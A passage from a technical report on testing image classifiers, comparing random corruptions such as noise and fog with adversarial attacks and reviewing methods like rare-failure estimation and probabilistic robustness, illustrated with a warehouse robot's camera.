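Sutton and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on other networks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 categories apart and found adversarial changes for about 90% of the test pictures. They then gave each of these pictures 2,000 random changes up to ten times as long as its adversarial change. For a typical pair of categories, 41% of the pictures changed label, whereas at most about 0.02% would have if the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest error. For two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the shares were 2.5% and 1.4%, compared with practically none for a flat boundary.

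Their attack seems to have searched along a single direction, so it probably overestimated the distances. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary at about 0.6 times the measured distance would explain most of the result. Random changes were still far weaker than adversarial ones of the same length, as the half-space model predicts. But the formula predicts the rough scale of a distance better than its exact value.

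Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error, for which the theorem sets a strict limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, ran PGD from every copy and took the median distance. All five networks came close to the limit. A network at the limit can increase this distance only by making fewer errors in noise, and Ford and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to this reduction in errors.

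### Training against noise or against attacks

If the two kinds of error are linked, training against one should also reduce the other. The CIFAR-10-C results agree with this for noise:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 | Noise training, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
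| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| All corruption types tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points on the three kinds of noise, even though it did not use random noise. The overall gain was smaller, partly because accuracy fell on foggy and low-contrast images. Training on noise made the networks somewhat harder to attack, but less so than adversarial training did.

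The gain is modest partly because networks trained on noise still make many errors in noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 was right on 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. The remaining errors were also spread across many pictures. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1% in noise. If the boundary were flat, each of those pictures would lie within 0.31 of an error.

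### A digit reader that breaks the pattern

Ford and colleagues themselves report an exception on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with adversarial training that they tested resists small changes to the pixels, but it copes with most kinds of random noise worse than a network with ordinary training.

| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
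| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (isolated wrong pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The digits are almost purely black and white, so a network can remove small changes by first rounding each pixel to black or white, and this network appears to do so. If the adversary can only change each pixel by less than half the range from black to white, rounding removes the whole attack. Gaussian noise has no such limit. At σ = 0.3, it pushes about 5% of the pixels past the halfway mark, and rounding then makes those pixels completely wrong.

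The boundary of such a network is far from flat. For a digit with an error rate of 21.8% in this noise, the half-space formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. But if the network rounds perfectly and the digit is purely black and white, the nearest error must be at least 0.5 away, because at least one pixel must cross the halfway mark. The isoperimetric inequality still holds for the noisy digits, since the noise leaves many pixels so close to the halfway mark that a tiny change makes them round the other way.

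An engineer therefore can't convert an error rate in noise into a distance to the decision boundary without some evidence that the boundary is nearly flat. Rounding pixels to black or white is less useful for photographs, because it would destroy the information in the shades between.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

The derivation also assumes that the noise changes each pixel independently. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, worked out what happens with other kinds. For Gaussian noise whose values are related from pixel to pixel, only its strength along *w* matters. If $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, a linear classifier has

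$$d=-\sigma_w\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose a lamp flickers, so that all 3,072 values in a picture rise or fall together by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the classifier's total depends only on overall brightness, the flicker moves pictures straight towards or away from the boundary, and $\sigma_w$ is 5.54. At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is then 12.9 away, not 0.23. The flicker causes no errors if the total depends only on differences between pixels, however close the boundary is.

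Franceschi and colleagues study uniform noise ranging from sparse noise, which mostly affects a few pixels, to small dense errors from rounding pixel values. For most of these types, the gap between random and worst-case changes is again proportional to √*n* if *w* points in a random direction.

The results also apply to curved boundaries that stay between two parallel planes near the picture. The boundary must stay almost flat out to the distance the noise reaches, so in the CIFAR-10 example, flatness near the closest error is not enough. Plots of an ImageNet network's boundary along random directions showed very little curvature, which is some evidence that this condition holds.

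This theory does not cover fog and blur, because the change they make depends on the image. A network's error rate on foggy images therefore cannot be used to estimate the distance to its nearest adversarial example.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude from their experiments that robustness to attacks is independent of robustness to common perturbations such as blur, noise and rotation. The half-space model makes no prediction about blur or rotation, so it is compatible with their conclusion there. For noise, their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the large gains that adversarial training brought on CIFAR-10-C.

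### Excusable and inexcusable errors

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, asked whether a network's adversarial errors are the same kind of mistake as its ordinary ones. They could not test this with photographs, because nobody knows exactly where one category ends and another begins. So they wrote a program that draws curves in 60-by-60-pixel images, and the network has to decide whether each curve crosses itself. The program computes the correct answer from the numbers that define the curve. They could also estimate how close each curve was to the true boundary between the two categories by changing these numbers slightly until the correct answer changed.

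They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these pictures, and it got 98.75% of new ones right. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the pictures it got wrong, 53% were within the smallest distance they measured from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures. Then they attacked the network:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| On the numbers that define the curve, at the most effective strength | 94.8% |
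| On the pixels, up to a distance of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack after noise training at σ = 0.08 | 92.84% |

The pixel attack's changes are hard to see at this strength, and it worked on easy pictures as well as hard ones. Many of the errors were blatant, such as missing a crossing in the middle of a large loop. When the attack could change only the curve itself, so that the program could still have drawn the result, it seldom succeeded, and then mostly near the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats conclude that most adversarial examples lie outside the set of pictures the network trained on.

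These results show that a network can make only understandable mistakes on clean pictures and still make absurd ones on inputs close to almost every picture. This contradicts a simple reading of the 2019 argument, that adversarial errors are just the ordinary errors of an imperfect network. But Ford and colleagues infer the existence of adversarial examples from errors on pictures with random noise, which also lie outside the set of clean pictures. Noise training removed about 92% of the successful attacks in the curve experiment, which fits their argument well. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary.

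Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to work as well on photographs. ImageNet has about a fiftieth as many training pictures as they used, and some of its photographs have several defensible labels. Higher resolution also makes the defence harder. With 120 by 120 pixels, the noise-trained network stayed 96.50% accurate at a distance of 0.15, but only 88.52% accurate at 0.30. A distance of 0.30 at this resolution is the same change per pixel as 0.15 in the smaller pictures.

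### Later tests

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 distance measurements on a large model trained on web images, such as CLIP, or on a VLA. The half-space fit has therefore been found only in older, smaller networks.

The closest later test is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared training methods by training 229 models, including large vision transformers, on seven image collections. It measured each model's resistance to attacks and its probability of answering correctly after a small random change. Adversarial training usually improved both. In most cases it also protected against random changes better than the methods designed for that purpose, though it lowered accuracy on clean images. Training for random changes did not generally make models robust to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise cites an earlier study in which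 training with random perturbations left models with almost no worst-case robustness.

The half-space formula predicts this imbalance, even though it seems to count against the claim that the two kinds of robustness go together. Suppose noise training cuts a CIFAR-10 network's error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to one in a million. The distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.48, so an adversary who can change the image by up to 0.5 still succeeds every time. If adversarial training pushes the nearest error beyond 0.5, the error rate in noise must fall below about one in three million, as long as the boundary is flat.

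Frequent errors in Gaussian noise give the robot's engineer good evidence that the network is vulnerable to attack, and for noisy frames the theorem guarantees that errors are close by. Rare errors in noise are much weaker evidence of safety. Even if the network misclassifies only one noisy image in a million, an adversary could succeed by changing each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about two grey levels.

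## What targeted tests and random corruptions each miss

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineer makes 1,000 copies of one clean frame, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and the network labels all 1,000 correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a flawless run of *n* copies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run one time in twenty is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

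With 1,000 copies, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but can't rule out 0.2%. A camera that records ten frames a second for eight hours a day produces 288,000 frames, so a 0.2% failure rate would mean 576 wrong labels a day. If each of the 1,000 copies comes from a different frame, the 0.3% limit applies only to the average over frames, and the network could still fail on every corrupted copy of one or two frames in a thousand.

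Much rarer errors can still be close to the clean picture. With a flat boundary and σ = 0.1, an error that the noise hits once in a billion draws is only 0.60 away. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, the engineer would need to test three billion noisy copies of that one picture without a single error, which takes 35 days at 1,000 copies a second. PGD follows the gradient of the network's loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and can often find such an error in about a hundred steps.

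Whether this matters depends on the source of the corruption. At 288,000 frames a day, the camera's own noise would produce the one-in-a-billion error about once every nine and a half years, while an adversary could produce it in every frame.

### Fog and contrast after adversarial training

An attack with a small budget has the opposite weakness, because it never tries large changes. A program that lowers contrast moves every pixel towards the picture's average brightness *m*:

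$$c(x)=m+k\,(x-m)$$

With *k* = 0.5, a pixel 100 grey levels above the average changes by 50. A common attack budget limits the change in each value to 8 grey levels, so a search within that budget cannot produce such a picture.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives the results for three CIFAR-10 networks level by level:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
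|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, level 1 | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Contrast, level 3 | 93.7% | 82.1% | 63.7% |
| Contrast, level 5 | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |
| Fog, level 1 | 94.9% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Fog, level 3 | 94.0% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Fog, level 5 | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |

The adversarially trained network was right on about 87% of clean pictures, compared with about 95% for the ordinary one, so about 8 points of each gap are not due to fog or contrast. But at level 5 the gaps are 30 and 32 points. A tester who measured only resistance to small attacks would have rated the adversarially trained network higher and missed both losses. Testing only with Gaussian noise would have been no safer, because the noise-trained network did even worse at level 5.

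### The explanation from image frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why the same training helps with noise but hurts with fog. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are coarse patterns, such as a gradual change of brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are fine patterns, such as differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns.

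For each corruption *c*, they took the difference between the damaged and the clean picture and measured what share of its energy is in fine patterns:

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}$$

Here *H* is a filter that keeps only the fine patterns. The share is low for fog and contrast, which mainly change coarse patterns, and higher for noise, which changes coarse and fine patterns about equally. Yin and colleagues suggest that noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore fine patterns and rely on coarse ones. The network then performs better on noise and many kinds of blur but worse when fog alters the coarse patterns.

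The researchers tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. The other two networks were much less sensitive to fine waves and slightly more sensitive to the coarsest. When the researchers added noise made only of very coarse patterns, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

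A further experiment by Yin and colleagues is more convincing because it uses neither attacks nor noise training. They trained a network with a fixed filter in front of it.

| Accuracy | No filter | Fine patterns removed | Coarsest patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
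| ImageNet, fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet, shot noise | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% |

Removing fine patterns reproduced the trade-off on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Removing the coarsest patterns even made the network better at handling fog and low contrast on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

The explanation works less well as a guide to training. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest, although their theory predicted an improvement. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns but not coarse ones, because those contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to coarse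 patterns destroy the normal statistics of photographs. Fog also has a structure that independent random waves lack, even if their average strengths match.

The loss in fog is better established than the loss in low contrast. Yin and colleagues seem to have used the same adversarially trained network as Ford and colleagues but a different ordinary one, which averaged 82.3% over the five contrast levels, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network Ford and colleagues used. The adversarially trained network is only 5 points behind Yin and colleagues' ordinary network on contrast, less than the 9-point gap on clean pictures. In fog, it is 17 to 18 points behind both ordinary networks.

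Better accuracy on noise does not always come with worse accuracy in fog. A network trained with AutoAugment, without the brightness and contrast alterations, scored 94.6% in fog and 95.3% on contrast, and it also beat the ordinary network on all types of noise. Whether adversarial training seems to help can also depend on the metric. It raised the average accuracy over all corruption types from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100% to 108%. One reason is brightness, where the error rate rose from 5.1% for the baseline to 13.0% for the adversarially trained network, giving the latter a corruption error of 255% for that type.

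### Random noise as a check on defences

Some defences stop an attack without removing any errors. Suppose a program rounds each pixel coarsely before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The errors remain, and an adversary who gets around the rounding can still exploit them.

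Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet in Gaussian noise. The defences included using fewer grey levels, JPEG compression, a denoising network, and random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that none of them made networks harder to attack. None improved accuracy in random noise either, although training a network on noise did.

This check is sensitive because, in the half-space model, a small increase in the distance to the boundary greatly reduces the error rate. If a defence moves a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.29 away, a gain of about a quarter, the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from 1% to about 0.18%. In 10,000 noisy copies, the tester would count about 18 errors instead of 100. The inventors of these defences could have run the check in an afternoon, because it needs no gradient and no skill in designing attacks.

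Checking whether a defence improves accuracy in noise can raise a false alarm, and Ford and colleagues applied this check only after the defences had failed. The adversarially trained MNIST network from the previous section resists small pixel changes, yet it did worse in Gaussian noise than the ordinary network. Passing the check also proves little, because noise training can greatly lower the error rate in noise while moving the nearest error only slightly. A tester should therefore treat a defence that brings no gain in noise as suspect and attack it with methods that don't depend on its gradient.

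### Searching for the worst fog

A tester can also search for fog patterns that fool a network. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) adapted the diamond-square program that draws ImageNet-C's cloud patterns. An attack chooses the values that are normally random, aiming to make the network give a particular wrong answer. For snow, the attack chooses the brightness and direction of the flakes. In their example pictures, light snow chosen by the attack caused confident mistakes, while heavier random snow had little effect.

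Such fog is no longer a corruption by this report's definition, because the attack uses the model to choose it. The full diamond-square algorithm also gives nearly every pixel its own random amount, so the search can adjust tens of thousands of numbers and may find a pattern that no real cloud would form. A failure then shows that the program can produce a pattern that makes the model fail, but not that the robot will ever encounter it.

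The engineer can get a more practical result by searching over a few physical settings. With 30 fog densities and 30 positions of the ceiling lamp, the engineer can test all 900 combinations on every frame. This finds the worst combination on the list, which an average over random fog would not show, and every combination could occur in the building. It can still miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range between two neighbouring settings.

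### Attacks that the defence was not built for

Kang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial training protects a network against attacks it has not trained on. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them with six attacks: fog, snow, elastic warping, JPEG (altering the wave patterns inside a compressed picture), Gabor (covering the picture with striped texture) and L1 (limiting the total change to the pixel values).

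They faced the problem of comparing fog with warping, and they solved it with specialists. For each attack *A* and each of six strengths $\varepsilon_k$, they found the best accuracy that a network achieved after training against that very attack. They call this ATA. A tested network's score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

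where Acc is its own accuracy under the attack. A score of 100 means that it does as well as the specialists. Kang and colleagues also chose the six strengths of each attack so that the specialists' accuracies were similar across attacks. The third strength of fog is thus roughly as hard, for a network prepared for it, as the third strength of snow.

The table shows networks trained with two common kinds of attack. One limits the change to each pixel value, and the other limits the total distance from the clean picture.

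| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, per-pixel attack | Mean UAR, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel limit of 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel limit of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel limit of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Distance limit of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the per-pixel limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against the attack used in training but lowered it against the other six, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would have chosen the network that did worse against the others. Training on both kinds of attack at once barely helped, with a best mean of 50.9.

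Training with a distance limit improved the score against every unforeseen attack except fog. This result fits the frequency explanation, since fog changes coarse patterns, and shows that the weakness extends beyond random fog and small pictures. In a separate comparison of networks trained on all of ImageNet, the augmentation method AugMix raised a ResNet-50's fog score from 15.8 to 28.6 without using any attacks.

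Six attacks are a small sample, and a good mean score across them doesn't guarantee a good score on a seventh. *Position* (2024) credits Kaufmann and colleagues with a set of 18 attacks, but notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still concerns changes people cannot see.

### Estimating rare failure rates

Between average accuracy and the worst case lies the failure rate itself, which may be far too small for plain sampling. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate it with multi-level splitting, a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. It relies on a measure of how close the network is to a mistake:

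$$s(x)=\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the network's score for label *i*, and *y* is the correct label. The measure is negative while the correct label has the highest score and reaches zero when a wrong label's score equals it. For a frame that shows a person, it rises as the score for "clear" approaches the score for "person".

The method works as follows, with numbers chosen for illustration:

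1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies of the frame and compute *s* for each.
2. Find the level that the highest 10% exceed, and discard the other 900 copies.
3. Duplicate the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 100 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the level. The rule for accepting steps keeps the copies distributed like ordinary noise that happens to lie above the level.
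5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, which means that the copies are actual failures.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. After nine rounds it is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and the program has run the network about 800,000 times. Plain sampling would need a billion runs on average to find one failure, and many more for a reliable estimate. The method also produces examples of the failures for the engineer to examine.

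If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the program once the estimate falls below a chosen limit and report the rate as zero. This is a statistical conclusion, not a proof, and it can be wrong. The method depends on *s* rising as the copies approach a failure. If a network had an isolated fault like Classifier A's from the first section, with no drop in confidence nearby, no rise in *s* would guide the copies toward it. The estimate also holds only for the kind of noise the tester specified.

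Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, first compute which regions of the input space might contain failures, then sample those regions more heavily and correct for the extra weight. Webb and colleagues, who have a similar goal, avoid such weighted sampling because it works poorly when there are many input values, and a camera picture has thousands or millions.

### Requiring success on nearly all changes

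*Probabilistically Robust Learning* turns the failure rate into a pass mark for each picture. A picture passes if the network is wrong on at most a share ρ of the random changes δ around it, and the network's score is the share of pictures that pass:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\leq\rho\Big]$$

The share of frames on which a network is wrong on at most a fraction ρ of the noisy copies can differ from its average accuracy. Suppose two networks are each right on 98% of all noisy frames. One is wrong on 2% of the copies of every frame, and the other is wrong on every copy of one frame in fifty and right on all the others. With ρ = 1%, the first network scores 0% and the second 98%. The first network's mistakes may disappear in the robot's next frame, but the second will miss the same person for as long as the scene stays the same.

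The number of random changes a tester must try rises quickly as ρ shrinks. To show with 95% confidence that a picture passes at ρ = 1%, the tester must try 299 random changes without the model making a mistake. At ρ = 0.1%, the number is about 3,000.

Robey and colleagues, who proposed the measure, argue that a few rare changes account for much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, so a network allowed to fail on those changes could keep more of it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, their training method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points when networks had to succeed on 99% of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the approach to control theory, where engineers also design for high probability instead of the worst case. The approach suits a robot that faces only sensor noise, but an adversary would look for the 1% of changes on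 which the network is allowed to fail.

### An attack beside snow

Some benchmarks report random corruptions and attacks in the same table, so the two can be compared. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested bird's-eye-view models with seven natural corruptions and three attacks, at three levels each. One attack, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), searches for a small change that pushes the model's score below a target. Scores are the overlap (IoU) between predicted and true vehicle areas. On clean images, BEVFormer scored 46.7 and LSS, an older model, scored 33.0.

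| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W: largest change per value, in grey levels | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Snow: intensity setting | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| BEVFormer under C&W | 25.0 | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| BEVFormer in snow | 32.9 | 27.1 | 24.4 |
| LSS under C&W | 11.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| LSS in snow | 17.7 | 8.3 | 4.8 |

The attack seems worse than snow for BEVFormer, and for LSS it is worse at level 1 but milder at levels 2 and 3. Neither comparison means much, because there is no common scale for comparing a change of 8 grey levels with a snow intensity of 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues say they chose the levels to avoid excessive drops in performance, which does not provide such a scale. The comparison would at least have a definite meaning if the levels were set using specialists like those of Kang and colleagues, or matched by accuracy on a reference model.

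Even the two attacks can't be compared level by level, because Zhuo and colleagues allowed C&W four times as large a change as PGD at every severity level. Averaged over the levels, C&W did more harm than PGD to all four of the models they scored by IoU. But at the only limit the attacks shared, 4 grey levels (severity level 3 for PGD and level 1 for C&W), PGD was much stronger. It reduced BEVFormer's score to 11.4, compared with 25.0 for C&W.

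RESBev is an add-on for such models. It predicts the current overhead map from the previous one and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction with the current images. It raised BEVFormer's average score from 17.6 to 39.7 under C&W and from 28.1 to 38.9 in snow, although neither was among the five disturbances it was trained on.

The gain in snow is easier to interpret than the gain under attack. Snow is the same for every model, but an attack counts as a worst case only for the system it was computed against. If the attack was computed against plain BEVFormer, the score with RESBev shows only that this attack no longer works once RESBev is added. Zhuo and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks with RESBev in place. The scores give some reason to doubt that they did, since BEVFormer and LSS with RESBev both did slightly better under C&W than in snow, and LSS lost only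 0.2 points between the weakest and the strongest attack.

Plain LSS lost 57% of its score when one of six cameras failed, and 64% when the pictures became 15% darker. These losses are out of proportion to the damage, so something else in the set-up may also have lowered the scores.

### Patches and physical objects

A limit on the change per pixel describes an adversary who can alter the data between the camera and the network. An adversary who can only place an object in the warehouse has different limits. The object can be as conspicuous as the adversary likes, but it covers only part of the picture and has to work from several distances and angles and in changing light. Kang and colleagues mention earlier studies of this kind of attack that used stop signs and spectacle frames.

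Such a test combines both approaches because the adversary chooses the object and the surroundings vary at random. Random stickers or black squares can't replace it because they test only how well the network handles missing parts of the picture. Nor can a small-budget attack on the whole picture, because the changes it allows are too faint. A full test needs real objects and a real camera, so it is slow, and it covers only the objects the testers thought to make.

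### Comparing the tests

| Test | Question | Who or what chooses the input | Cost | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | How often does the network fail under this kind of damage? | A random program, without reference to the network | Low: one run per damaged picture | The failure rate is below about 3/*n* after *n* flawless independent draws | The network fails at roughly this rate if the damage occurs as simulated |
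| Small-budget attack | Is there an error within a set distance? | A search that uses this network | Moderate: tens to hundreds of steps per picture, repeated for every network | This search found no nearby error; a better one might | A nearby error certainly exists, however rare it is in random noise |
| Unforeseen attacks | Does a defence work beyond the attack used in training? | Several searches of different kinds | High: several attacks and strengths | The defence is not limited to its training attack | The defence is narrower than its main score suggests |
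| Worst setting of a natural corruption | Which realistic condition is worst? | A search over a few physical settings | Moderate: one run per combination and picture | No tested combination causes a failure | This condition needs a fix or an operating limit |
| Rare-failure estimation | How small is the failure rate? | Random steps that keep the inputs closest to failure | High: often hundreds of thousands of runs per picture | The rate is probably below the chosen limit for this kind of noise | Failures exist, with an estimated rate and examples |
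| Success on nearly all changes | On how many pictures is the failure rate below ρ? | A random program, many times per picture | Moderate to high: about 3/ρ runs per picture | Random changes will seldom cause errors on these pictures | Some pictures fail too often, even if the average is good |
| Physical or patch attack | Can an object in the scene cause a failure? | An adversary chooses the object; the surroundings vary | Very high: real objects and repeated trials | The tested objects did not work in the tested conditions | Somebody with access to the scene could cause this failure |
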